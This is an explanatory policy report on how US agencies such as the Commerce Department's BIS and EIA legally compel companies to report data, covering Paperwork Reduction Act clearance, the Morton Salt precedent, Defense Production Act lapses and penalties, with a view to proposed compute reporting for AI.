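# Federal precedents for compelling technical data from private industry

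## What does a federal agency need before it can make companies report data?

Much of what the United States government knows about private industry comes from forms that companies fill in. Some of these forms are voluntary, but others are mandatory collections, which the recipient, known as the respondent, is legally required to answer. The Commerce Department, for example, sends out industrial base surveys, which cover the capacity and health of industries that matter to national defense. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the Energy Department, asks energy companies about fuel, output and prices. Internet providers tell the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) where they offer service, and businesses of nearly every kind report sales and payroll to the Census Bureau.

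Proposals for a compute reporting regime have brought new attention to these programs. Such a regime would legally require AI developers, cloud providers or data-center operators to tell the government about large computing clusters or about training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. The respondents would be a few rich companies that are secretive about this information. The agencies running the older programs have long dealt with reluctant companies, and each had to put certain things in place before it could send out a mandatory form.

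### Why compel what an agency could ask for

Sometimes an agency should start with a voluntary survey. EIA (2026) announced in March 2026 that it had identified 196 companies running data centers in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and would ask each to voluntarily report the energy use of at least one site. A letter dated the same day, released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), urged EIA to require yearly reports. In a letter to Warren, EIA described the voluntary pilots as the most efficient way to learn which questions would yield good data, and said a mandatory survey would follow.

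An agency can test its questions on volunteers, but voluntary replies are much less useful for measuring an industry. A company with an awkward figure has the most reason not to respond, and nobody can tell from the other replies how large that figure was. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), still the leading decision on this subject, Justice Robert Jackson described the power at issue as one of getting information from those best able to give it and "most interested in not doing so."

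Mandatory reporting also helps companies that would have reported voluntarily. If only one of two competing cloud providers reports the size of its data centers, it takes a risk that its rival avoids. Requiring both to report removes that disadvantage. A legal duty may also help a provider that has promised its customers secrecy, because it can cite the duty to explain why it reported.

A voluntary survey saves the agency little paperwork, because it needs the same White House clearance as a mandatory one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024). In *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act*, Mechanick (2025) argues for keeping some review of both, citing the scholar Stuart Shapiro's finding that many people mistake voluntary federal forms for mandatory ones.

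### The parts of a mandatory collection

Federal agencies have no general right to demand data from companies, so an agency needs authority from Congress. To work in practice, that authority must come with a definition of who must report what, a penalty for not reporting, a rule on who may see and use the data, and a budget.

The Federal Trade Commission Act, the law behind the Morton Salt case, authorizes the agency to require reports, defines what they cover and sets a penalty for not filing, all in a few lines. Under section 6, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may require corporations engaged in commerce to file reports on their organization, business, conduct, practices and management. Under section 10 as it stood in 1950, a corporation that failed to file for thirty days after a notice of default owed the government $100 for each day the failure continued.

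That definition is extremely broad. A technical collection usually needs a more precise one, with a threshold that a company can check against its own records. EIA's proposed survey of data centers, announced in November 2026, would start at one megawatt and reach about 1,400 filers, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). A fifty-megawatt threshold would presumably exclude most of those filers, which would eliminate most of the paperwork but also lose some of the information.

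An agency must settle how it will protect confidential data early, because the White House budget office checks for this before any form goes out. Under its regulation, *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1995), the office will ordinarily refuse a form that demands trade secrets unless the agency can show that it has procedures to protect them. It will also ordinarily refuse a pledge of confidentiality that has no basis in a statute or regulation. The protection must therefore exist in law, and it must still apply when someone requests the data under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which opens federal records to anyone unless an exemption applies.

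The agency also needs money to pay staff who maintain the list of respondents, follow up with those who do not reply and notice when an answer is off by a factor of a thousand. Jackson observed that agencies sometimes leave "unquestioned powers" unused for lack of funds. The budget office's regulation provides a small safeguard by requiring the agency to certify that the office responsible for a form has planned and allocated resources for processing the answers.

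### The Paperwork Reduction Act route

Most collections from ten or more persons need Paperwork Reduction Act clearance, the approval of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is the White House budget office. Congress passed the act in 1980 and rewrote it in 1995. A unit inside OMB, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), does the reviewing. The ordinary route, as it stands in the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* and in OMB's regulation, goes like this:

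1. The agency drafts the questions and estimates how many hours they will cost respondents. An office with some independence from the program that wants the data reviews the draft.
2. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and takes comments from the public for 60 days.
3. After considering the comments, the agency submits the form to OMB and publishes another notice. The public now has 30 days to comment to OMB directly.
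4. OMB approves the form, orders changes or refuses it. It has 60 days, counted from the submission or the notice, whichever comes later.
5. With approval comes a control number, which the agency must display on the form. OMB can approve a form for three years at most. To keep asking after that, the agency has to seek comments and approval again.

Most agencies estimate that the process takes six to nine months from first draft to decision, according to *PRA approval process*, a guide that OIRA maintains. EIA announced its proposed data-center survey on November 27, 2026, and comments close on January 26, 2027, Voltgrid News reported; the second notice and OMB's review come after that. A new form has no control number at this stage, so EIA's notice for another new survey, on factories' energy use and spending, had "1905-NEW" in its place. If OMB misses its deadline, the agency can get a control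 number without OMB's approval, but only for a year. An agency can also seek emergency approval, which lasts at most 180 days, and a collection that is part of a proposed rule can share the rule's comment period.

OMB is supposed to ask whether the agency needs the information, whether it could get it elsewhere, and whether the information will have "practical utility", meaning actual rather than theoretical use. The regulation also bars an agency from requiring reports more often than quarterly, or written answers in less than 30 days, unless it can demonstrate a statutory requirement or another substantial need. Some collections do qualify for an exception, such as EIA's weekly petroleum surveys. An agency that wanted developers to report a training run within days of its start would have to demonstrate such a need, or Congress would have to require the reporting by statute.

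Mechanick, whose study was published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, doubts that the comment periods do much good but thinks fairly well of the review. Government auditors who sampled collections approved in May 2004 estimated that 7 percent of the 60-day notices had drawn any comment, and Shapiro found in 2012 that 8.7 percent of active collections had drawn one at their latest review. Agencies still wait out the periods, and Mechanick argues that some give up on useful data because of the wait. The review can catch duplication. OIRA staff, for example, noticed that Customs and Border Protection and the Coast Guard were collecting overlapping data from the same commercial ships, and pressed them to end the overlap. A form aimed at the largest technology companies would probably draw comments, and it might well duplicate another agency's form, given how many offices now take an interest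 in data centers.

OMB's refusal is normally final, but a multi-member independent regulatory agency can override it by majority vote for up to three years. After the 1973 oil embargo, critics blamed budget-office review for unfinished federal investigations of the oil and gas industries, and Congress exempted the independent agencies from OMB review. The FTC, one of those agencies, said the change made no significant difference to its investigations. The 1980 act restored OMB review but let the agencies override a refusal by vote. Of the four programs above, only the FCC's belongs to an agency with this override power. The White House can stop the other three at the clearance stage unless Congress has specifically mandated the collection. In that case, OMB must treat the collection as necessary and may question only the choices that Congress left to the agency.

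### Ten persons, and the form without a number

Mechanick traces the Paperwork Reduction Act's ten-person threshold to the Federal Reports Act of 1942, which required agencies to get the budget director's approval before putting identical questions to ten or more people. The count today covers any twelve-month period, and "persons" includes companies and states. Separately incorporated subsidiaries also count if the company that receives the questions can be expected to pass them on, but employees who answer for their employer do not.

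An agency can avoid the procedure by writing to only nine companies, provided they are a modest part of their industry. Under OMB's regulation, a request to all or most of an industry is presumed to involve ten or more persons, however few companies there are, and a reporting duty in a rule of general applicability counts as ten or more automatically. Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, so a questionnaire to all of them would fall under the presumption. The act doesn't cover questions to a single company, or an investigation of particular companies once the agency has opened a case file on them, but an agency can't use either exception to survey an industry.

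If an agency skips clearance, 44 U.S.C. § 3512 bars it from penalizing anyone for ignoring a covered form that lacks a valid control number. The same bar applies if the agency failed to tell the respondent that a form without a valid number needs no answer. The respondent can raise this as a "complete defense" at any point, before the agency or in court. An agency can therefore lose a fine because its control number expired, even if its statute was sound and its question was reasonable.

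Congress, but not the agency, can get around this by writing the duty to report into a statute. *Public protection*, the version of the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, does not rule out penalties in that case, and its examples are tax returns and notices of hazardous-waste exports. Section 3512 itself contains no such exception, so it is safer to have both a duty in the statute and a current number on the form.

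### What the Constitution allows

A company may also object that the government has no right to ask for information, as two salt companies did in the 1940s. The FTC had ordered Morton Salt, International Salt, eighteen other producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing practices, and a court of appeals had enforced the order. The companies filed reports on their compliance, and the FTC took no further action for about four years. In September 1947 it demanded a complete statement of prices and terms of sale, with price lists and freight-rate books going back to January 1944. Some producers answered satisfactorily. Morton and International replied that they had continued to comply and doubted that the FTC could require any further report.

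The companies won in the district court and the court of appeals but lost in the Supreme Court. They had called the order a fishing expedition, and Justice Jackson was willing to assume that it was. He reasoned that courts may not go on fishing expeditions because they exist to decide disputes, but an agency resembles a grand jury and can investigate on mere suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. It did not matter that the FTC had never used its power in this way, and corporations could not claim the same privacy as individuals.

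A demand for information passes the test from the case if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

EIA might send a cement maker a form asking how many tons of coal each of its kilns burned last year. EIA has the authority to ask, since Congress has empowered it to collect information from major energy consumers. The demand is definite because it asks for one number per kiln, in tons, for a stated year. It is relevant because coal use is what an energy survey measures. If the form also asked for "all records concerning customers," the company could reasonably object that it can't tell which records the request covers, and that its customer list has little to do with coal. EIA might be able to keep part of the question by narrowing it to customers who buy the plant's waste heat.

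Jackson expected this sort of negotiation. The salt companies had never asked the FTC to narrow or clarify its order, and the Court was unsympathetic when they complained of the burden for the first time on appeal. One company warned that the FTC might next require car makers to file automobiles with their reports. The Court answered that the agency's power stopped well short of that, wherever its exact limits were. It left open the harder question of what a company can do if an agency lets ruinous daily penalties accumulate while avoiding the lawsuit in which a judge could review the demand.

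This constitutional test is relatively easy for an agency to pass, and its first condition depends on what the statute authorizes. A company will usually do better arguing that Congress never authorized the agency's question than that the Constitution forbids it.

### Statistical use and regulatory use

Before it answers, the cement maker will also want to know what the government may do with the number. Statistical use means using answers only to describe groups, never to act for or against an identified respondent. Regulatory use means acting on a particular company's answer, for instance by fining it, inspecting it or denying it a permit. The U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* (2022), in its corresponding definitions, also treats release of the data under FOIA as a nonstatistical purpose. These definitions are part of the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency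 Act (CIPSEA), which limits data collected under its confidentiality pledge to statistical use.

Suppose that the kilns burned more coal than the plant's air permit allows. If EIA collected the figure under a statistical pledge, it can include the tons in a published national total, but it may not give the company's answer to the environmental regulator. If the collection is regulatory, the same figure can be used as evidence in an enforcement case. A company can therefore leave the statistical form to an engineer, but it will send the regulatory form through its legal department, which will read each definition as narrowly as it reasonably can. Congress gave much the same reason when it wrote the pledge into law, finding that a loss of trust makes statistics less accurate and less complete. Even with the pledge in place, an agency may pass false answers to prosecutors under the statutes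 that punish them.

Companies get no such limit unless a statute provides it. The salt companies argued that the FTC could use its reporting power only for general economic surveys, but the Court thought it would be odd to make an agency collect information for some of its duties and then carry out the rest "as if the information did not exist." If a statute did limit a survey to statistical use, the government could learn how much computing power the country's data centers hold, but it could not use one company's answer to decide which cluster to inspect.

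### Durability

A collection is durable if it can survive lawsuits, changes of administration and budget cuts after it starts while still yielding usable data. The last condition matters because a form can remain in force for years while respondents submit unusable data. OMB can approve a form for at most three years, so every continuing collection comes up for renewal at least once in each four-year presidential term, which gives each administration a chance to drop or trim it.

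The four programs differ a good deal in what they ask and how often they ask it.

| Agency and collection | Main statute | Who reports | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, industrial base surveys | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Companies in the industry under study, often including suppliers | Whenever the department studies an industry |
| EIA, energy surveys | Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 | Energy producers and sellers, and some large energy users | From weekly to every few years, depending on the form |
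| FCC, Broadband Data Collection | Broadband DATA Act of 2020 | Fixed and mobile internet providers | Twice a year |
| Census Bureau, business surveys | Title 13 of the U.S. Code | Businesses in most industries, with samples of the smaller ones | Economic census every five years, with yearly and quarterly surveys in between |

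## How does the Commerce Department compel answers to industrial base surveys?

The Commerce Department runs these surveys through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also licenses exports of sensitive technology. BIS surveys companies when another part of the government, often the military, wants to know whether an industry could supply what it needs. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions* about its chip surveys reports over 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986. That is about four surveys a year, on subjects from rocket propulsion to healthcare products.

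BIS can compel companies to answer under section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (50 U.S.C. 4555). Congress passed the act early in the Korean War. It lets the president require factories to fill defense orders first and help companies pay for new capacity, and both are hard to do well without knowing what the factories can make.

### What section 705 allows

Subsection (a) gives the power to the president, who has delegated his authority under the act by executive order. As BIS set out in the Federal Register (2015), the president may require any person to file reports and keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take testimony under oath. The demand must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administering or enforcing the act.

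A company could once have argued that a study of an industry's general health fell outside that limit, since such a study is not obviously part of administering a law about defense orders and factory loans, especially when the government has no order or loan in mind. Congress addressed this in 2003 by adding that the power includes obtaining information for "industry studies" of how well American industry could support the national defense. BIS therefore doesn't have to show that it plans any action beyond the study.

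The study must still concern the national defense, but the definition of that term is much broader than it was in 1950, when it covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defense. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists the main additions as emergency preparedness (1994), the protection and restoration of infrastructure (2003) and homeland security (2009). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gives the current definition, which also includes energy production, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity."

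Under the Morton Salt test, a company can object that a question is outside the agency's authority, but with a definition this broad, it will rarely win that argument against BIS. A drug maker, for example, is unlikely to succeed by arguing that it sells no weapons, since drugs matter in an emergency. A challenge based on the words "industry studies" would probably be stronger, because they fit a one-time look at an industry better than a permanent duty to file reports. The reporting rule BIS proposed for AI developers in 2024 was closer to a permanent duty.

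If a company doesn't answer, BIS can subpoena it. If the company ignores the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court for an order, and defying that order is contempt of court. Under subsection (c), willful failure to comply is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine does not grow by the day, as it did under the Federal Trade Commission's law. BIS cannot impose fines itself under the section, so punishing a company requires a prosecutor willing to bring the case and prove that the company refused on purpose.

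Subsection (d) protects the answers by barring anyone from publishing or disclosing information that the president deems confidential or for which the company has requested confidential treatment. BIS deems every survey answer confidential and also lets companies request confidentiality, although it conceded in 2015 that the request was probably redundant. An official who willfully breaks the rule faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that willfully refuses to answer.

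The president can override this protection by determining that withholding the information is "contrary to the interest of the national defense." The under secretary who heads BIS now makes that decision under delegated authority, so the official in charge of the surveys can also release the answers. BIS's regulation doesn't require the under secretary to warn the company first or hear its objections.

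Subsection (d) also protects respondents less than a promise to use their answers only for statistics would. It restricts who outside the government may see an answer, but BIS's regulation under it doesn't limit what BIS itself may do with the answer. This could matter a good deal to some respondents, because many of the surveys include questions about export controls, which BIS enforces. A company that describes its foreign sales is reporting them to the agency that could penalize it for them. BIS promises that individual answers won't affect a company's eligibility for government funding, but it makes no similar promise about enforcement in either its legal notice or its answers to common questions.

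### From the statute to a procedure

Section 705 requires the government to publish regulations on how it will use the power. BIS's regulations are in part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations and took effect in August 2015, after BIS had been running surveys for almost thirty years. BIS received two public comments on the draft and made no changes in response to either. One called the Defense Production Act outdated, and the other was largely about insurance law.

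The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) posts the full text for survey recipients. Before sending a questionnaire, BIS staff must establish its scope and purpose, confirm that both fall within the act, and check that adequate data isn't already available to BIS from another authoritative source. If another agency has the data but can't share it, BIS may still ask companies for it. This exception presumably covers data that the Census Bureau collected under a promise to use it only for statistical purposes, so a company may have to report similar figures to both agencies.

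BIS can survey nearly anyone. The regulation defines "person" to include universities, charities, labor unions, state governments and even federal agencies. BIS may also question suppliers at any distance from the finished product, including a supplier of raw materials several transactions back.

BIS can exempt a recipient for any of these reasons:

- It has no physical presence in the United States.
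- It has no direct or indirect connection with the products or technology under study.
- It closed more than a year before the survey arrived, or has been in business for less than a year.
- Answering would be impractical or would take an undue amount of time.

A company cannot refuse to answer a survey because of a confidentiality agreement with a customer. Suppliers often promise their customers not to reveal what they buy, so the regulation explicitly makes the duty to answer override any private agreement. BIS can therefore ask one company for information about another.

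Recipients must also answer at the level of detail that BIS requested. In the regulation's own example, a company asked which customers order widget A may not respond with a list of all its customers. Giving a single total instead of itemized figures counts as noncompliance. This makes it harder for a company to appear cooperative while revealing little.

A company can ask for more time, and BIS usually grants extensions of up to two weeks if the company is making progress. A company that has requested an extension or an exemption must assume the original deadline stands until BIS replies.

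### One survey from request to report

Suppose the Navy suspects that only a few foundries can still cast the largest parts for its ships, and asks BIS for a study. The two agencies decide what the study should find out and choose survey recipients likely to have the information. They start with the foundries, but might also include alloy suppliers, a maker of casting equipment and a university laboratory that works on new casting methods.

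BIS then writes the questionnaire. Most of its surveys have sections on facilities, products, suppliers, customers, employment, finances and research, and this one would add questions about the size of castings each foundry can pour and how long it takes to fill an order. BIS and the White House budget office both review the draft. The approved form carries a control number and an estimate of the hours needed to complete it.

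Each foundry gets a letter that explains the purpose of the survey and how BIS will protect the answers. In its chip surveys, BIS gave companies 30 days to respond. BIS often finds that one person, usually a manager or a lawyer, takes charge and passes parts of the form to accounting, personnel and engineering. When the form is complete, a company official certifies that the answers are correct to the best of the company's knowledge.

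BIS checks each submission and commonly returns it with questions and a new deadline. It treats a survey as complete only when its own staff have certified it, and it encourages companies to send in unfinished drafts early so that they can get help. Drafters of a reporting law could easily overlook the staff time this takes, but without it BIS would have spreadsheets in which the same column meant different things for different companies.

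Finally, BIS combines the answers, writes findings and recommendations for the Navy, and may publish a report that contains only aggregate figures. But if there are only three foundries, two of them could work out the third's output by subtracting their combined output from a published total, so BIS would presumably have to leave that total out of the public version.

### What a generic clearance saves

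BIS has a generic clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, so it does not have to take each survey through the full procedure. After public comment, the budget office approves a general plan for many similar surveys and gives it one control number. BIS then submits each questionnaire for a shorter review, without another two rounds of public comment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a June notice about renewing this clearance, estimated that 28,000 respondents would spend 8 to 14 hours each, for a total of 308,000 hours a year. The average is 11 hours, and the total is about what 150 people work in a year. The notice lists the annual cost to the public as zero, which evidently leaves out pay for the time spent responding.

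The additive manufacturing survey that BIS announced in November 2026 will go to about 500 entities, less than 2 percent of 28,000. The 28,000 figure is presumably an allowance for a busy year. The estimate of hours may be too low, because BIS expected its chip survey to take 12 to 16 hours even though it described that survey as more narrowly focused than many of its others.

In a second notice that August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave speed as the reason for using a generic clearance. Under the ordinary procedure, an agency worried about a component shortage could wait most of a year before sending out its first question. But under a generic clearance, the public sees only a list of likely topics, such as employment, supply chains, finances, research and export controls, so companies can't comment on the wording of questions BIS hasn't written yet. A company can still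 raise a badly worded question with the survey staff when the form arrives, but by then it is under a deadline.

### Chips, drug ingredients and 3D printing

Congress ordered the broadest of the three recent surveys. Section 9904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 requires the commerce secretary to use section 705 for a mandatory survey of the microelectronics industry. BIS addressed the survey to organizations that support the design, production or distribution of microelectronics in the United States. Because Congress had mandated the collection, the budget office would have had little room to refuse it.

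Alongside that survey, BIS ran one on mature-node chips, which are made with older processes and still used in cars, appliances and weapons. BIS was concerned that Chinese manufacturers were adding capacity so fast that their chips could flood the American market. It asked companies how they obtained such chips, directly and indirectly. The recipients included important manufacturers and distributors of products that contain chips, in sectors that support national security and critical infrastructure, and companies that design or supply mature-node chips made in China.

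BIS told companies to answer from their own records and not to ask their suppliers for missing data. Companies could mark an answer as unavailable or uncertain, and in many sections they could estimate, which reduced the work of responding. But part of what BIS wanted to learn about was indirect purchases, such as the chips on finished circuit boards. A manufacturer that buys the boards may not know who made the chips, in which case it can't tell BIS even if the law requires it to answer.

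BIS has also surveyed the supply of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that give a medicine its effect. Its legal notice requires answers from "identified entities," which are companies BIS has chosen, rather than from every company above a set threshold. BIS therefore doesn't need to define in advance what makes a company important, and companies don't need a lawyer to work out whether they have to answer. But BIS can miss companies it has never heard of, so in the chip surveys it invited any company that thought it belonged on the list to get in touch.

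The notice also describes any forecasts in the survey as speculative and "for aggregate, statistical purposes." That may reassure a company nervous about putting guesses in writing, but the assurance comes from BIS, and section 705 doesn't itself guarantee statistical use.

The most recent survey concerns additive manufacturing, or 3D printing. According to Newsroom America, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced on November 16, 2026 that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing entities. The questions are about qualification, the process of proving that a printed part is good enough to use, especially its cost and duration. This is a good subject for an industrial base survey because each manufacturer knows how long its own parts took to qualify but has little reason to publish the figure, and the military can't tell from one contractor's experience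 whether the delay is typical.

### Refusals

It is hard to tell how many companies don't answer, because BIS gives no response rate in its clearance notices or its answers to common questions. Its 2015 rule describes the criminal penalty but cites no prosecutions. Perhaps nearly every company complies after reading the letter, or perhaps BIS lets some holdouts go because a lawsuit would take longer than the study. Missing answers could make the published totals much less accurate, particularly in an industry where a few companies account for most of the output.

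The maximum fine of $10,000 is less than a large company might pay a law firm to contest the survey. But the executive who decides to refuse might worry about prison, and defying a court order would be expensive. A pending House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would raise the maximum fine to $100,000, both for companies that withhold answers and for officials who leak them. It would also prohibit the president from using section 705 to collect sensitive personal information.

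### The sunset clause

The Defense Production Act has always had a sunset clause, which ends most of its powers on a set date unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, or about one every seventeen months. Four provisions are exempt, but section 705 isn't one of them, so BIS loses its power to require answers when the act lapses.

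Congress has let the act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. It was out of force from October 1990 to August 1991, which included all of the fighting in the Gulf War. The more recent lapse began after September 30, 2025 and ended when the president signed a stopgap spending law. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) dates the signing to November 12. That August, a law firm's commentary, Inside Government Contracts' *Forging a Modern Strategic Production Base* (2025), had judged that a gap would be "far from ideal, but not catastrophic." However, it was discussing the government's power to expand production, so its judgment may not apply to an interrupted survey.

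The renewals have become much shorter since then:

| Law | New expiration date |
|---|---|
| Defense authorization act passed in 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| Stopgap spending law of November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense authorization act passed in December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap spending law of September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The president signed the latest of these laws on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Section 2004 of the law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), only changes one date in the Defense Production Act.

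As of December 5, 2026, the act is therefore due to expire in six days, on the same day government funding runs out. On November 30, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Congress had not yet passed another stopgap, although Senator Mike Rounds expected one that would last until February or March. A new spending law would keep section 705 in force only if it again included a line extending the act.

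The DPA Modernization Act would renew the DPA for longer, until September 30, 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August. In June, Davidson (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed adding the bill to the House's annual defense authorization bill. The committee vote suggests that the DPA has few outright opponents, but it can still lapse by accident because its renewal is now attached to spending bills that Congress often fails to finish on time.

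The additive manufacturing survey shows how this could affect a study in progress. If BIS had sent its letters on the day of the announcement and allowed 30 days, as it did for chips, the answers would be due on December 16, five days after the act expires. A company that hadn't yet answered could wait, because BIS could not serve a new subpoena under section 705, and its regulation can't create a duty that the statute no longer supports. The control number on the form would still be valid, but it only removes a defense to a penalty. While the act was lapsed, BIS could only ask for voluntary answers.

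A company that willfully missed a deadline in November, before the act expired, could still face prosecution, because a general federal law, 1 U.S.C. § 109, preserves penalties incurred under a temporary statute before it expires. That would not help BIS much if most of the deadlines fell after the expiration date. Once Congress renewed the act, BIS could set new deadlines for the companies that had waited, but the study would be late and some of the early answers would be out of date.

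The lapse also creates a problem for companies that answered promptly. The confidentiality rule is part of section 705, and on a plain reading it expires along with the duty to report. The companies' data would still have some protection, because FOIA exempts confidential business information and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without authorization. But no statute in force would back the specific promise in BIS's letter until Congress acted.

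## What lets the Energy Information Administration demand data from energy companies and large users?

EIA's power to demand data has no expiration date, unlike BIS's, which must be renewed. EIA's authority goes back to the oil crisis of 1973, when Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States. The government relied largely on figures that energy companies supplied voluntarily, and it could not say how big the shortage was.

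*Information Is Power*, Maksimov's paper arguing for mandatory reporting by data centers, quotes from a 1974 Senate hearing. Senator Glenn Beall said that citizens were asking, "is there really a shortage of oil?" Another witness said that people were afraid of "being taken for suckers." The oil companies' figures may have been accurate, but they did little to settle the matter because the companies profited from high prices and nobody outside the industry could check what they reported.

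### The laws of 1974 to 1977

The Federal Energy Administration Act of May 1974 created the Federal Energy Administration and let its head demand reports from companies. The Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act of June 1974 added an overlapping power and penalties. Its stated purpose, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Reporting of energy information*, was to give the government and the public "reliable energy information."

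According to the notes printed with section 796 of title 15, the June law's reporting power was originally due to end on June 30, 1975, but Congress postponed the expiration date to the end of 1979 and then removed it in November 1978.

The May law set no penalty for ignoring a demand, so the agency could only issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it. In 1976 Congress extended the June law's penalties to demands made under the May law. Congress also told the agency to spare small businesses as far as practicable.

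By then the Federal Energy Administration was helping to run price controls and fuel allocation, so people would judge its policies by figures it produced itself. The 1976 act therefore set up a separate Office of Energy Information and Analysis, whose director could publish statistics and forecasts without getting anyone's approval of their substance.

The Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 turned that office into EIA. It abolished the Federal Energy Administration and gave its powers to the new secretary of energy, but required the secretary to delegate the information-gathering powers to EIA's administrator. The law that EIA cites on its electricity forms still gives the power to the "Administrator" of the Federal Energy Administration.

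Some of the reporting also outlasted the oil price controls. When President Reagan ended the controls in January 1981, he ordered the energy secretary to eliminate the related reports, except those needed for emergency planning or for energy information that the law required (the order is reprinted in the U.S. Code). The government would have had a much weaker case for keeping any of them if its only authority to collect data had come from the price-control law.

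### Who counts as a major consumer

EIA's main power to demand data comes from 15 U.S.C. 772, which covers anyone who owns or operates a facility or business premises and is "engaged in any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption." This includes owners and operators of oil wells, pipelines, refineries and power plants, as well as the energy industry's largest customers, such as steelworks and cement makers.

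Section 772 doesn't define "major" energy consumption. This has kept the law useful, since its drafters did not have to predict which industries would use the most energy fifty years later. In the letter released by Senator Warren's office, she and Senator Josh Hawley told EIA that the phrase gives it "explicit authority" to require data from data centers. That seems right for a site that draws as much power as a city. It is less obvious for a site that draws one or two megawatts, and its owner might ask a court to decide whether its consumption is major.

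EIA has less need to defend its authority to demand data from factories, because Congress has separately ordered it to survey manufacturers' energy use. But no company can be sure how far EIA's authority extends, and EIA has an interest in leaving the limits vague.

EIA's questions must also relate to the purposes of an energy law. EIA could ask a data center how much electricity it uses and probably how much of that goes to cooling. It would have a harder time justifying a question about what the computers were working on.

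Within those limits, EIA can require written answers to a questionnaire, under oath if it wishes, and set a reasonable deadline. A company must also identify where its data and projections came from, and when and how it produced them, which makes it harder to present a guess as a measurement.

EIA can check the answers in person. Its staff may visit a site at reasonable times, measure and sample the fuel stored there, copy records and question people. An inspector could compare the oil in a tank with the amount the company had reported, which would have addressed one of the public's main suspicions in 1974. If a company refuses, EIA, like BIS, can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it.

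Congress gave its own auditors, now the Government Accountability Office, the right to request the same companies' books and records. The auditors can issue a subpoena only if a congressional committee passes a resolution that names the companies and explains the need. Congress evidently wanted a way to check the industry's figures without relying entirely on the new agency.

### The penalties and how they grow

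Under 15 U.S.C. 797, a company that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $5,000. Unlike section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the law sets no prison term for withholding energy information.

The civil penalty has risen from $2,500 in 1974 to $13,273. It had reached $4,000 by 2016, when a new law required agencies to catch up with inflation. According to the Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2016), prices had risen by a factor of about 4.65 since 1974, which would have made the penalty about $11,600. But Congress had capped the catch-up increase at 150 percent, so the penalty rose only to $10,000. The rest of the increase came from yearly adjustments, the latest of them in the Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024). Because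 of the cap, the penalty is worth about a seventh less than it was in 1974.

The civil penalty did not increase for 2026. Agencies must base the annual inflation adjustment on the consumer price index for the previous October, and a lapse in government funding kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from publishing that figure in 2025. The White House budget office told agencies in April 2026 that it had cancelled the adjustment, according to *DOL Cancels This Year's Inflation Adjustment to Civil Penalties* (2026), a report from AIHA, an association of workplace-health professionals. The Department of Labor (2026) published a notice in May leaving its own penalties unchanged.

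The maximum fine for willful violations is still $5,000 because the inflation law covers only civil penalties. It is therefore less than the civil penalty for an ordinary failure to report, although the government can seek both.

These penalties can grow large because the department's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations treats each day as a separate violation. A company that withheld one report for a year could owe more than $4.8 million in civil penalties, compared with a maximum fine of $10,000 for ignoring a BIS survey. But the statute refers only to "each violation," so a company facing a large penalty might argue that one missing report is one violation, however late it is.

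The Energy Department can start a case by sending a notice of probable violation. The company has ten days to reply, and if it doesn't, the department treats the facts as conceded. The department can then issue an order, which the company has another ten days to appeal. Under the rule, the department is to serve its most urgent orders "by telex or telegram," which suggests that the procedure has had little recent use.

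The Energy Department can negotiate a settlement and collect the penalties, but it must refer the case to the Justice Department if the company won't settle. The Justice Department can also ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to report. A company that could easily afford the penalties would probably worry more about the injunction, since ignoring it would be contempt of court.

In 2025 the Department of Energy deleted parts of this rule that it thought merely repeated the statute. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, objected that the rule and the statute differed. The department replied in *Collection of Information Under the Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act* (2025) that it could remove requirements the statute did not mandate, and that violating the statute could still lead to penalties. The deletion probably made little difference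 to respondents, because the duty to report comes from Congress and EIA's forms cite the statute directly.

### What independence covers

The energy secretary, not EIA's administrator, signed that change to the rule. The administrator has considerable independence, but only for particular activities set out in the U.S. Code's *Energy Information Administration* (42 U.S.C. 7135).

The administrator does not need approval from anyone else in the Energy Department to collect or analyze information. Nor does anyone else in the federal government have to approve the substance of a statistical or forecasting report before the administrator publishes it. If EIA forecasts that gasoline prices will rise just before an election, neither the energy secretary nor the White House has a right to approve the forecast first.

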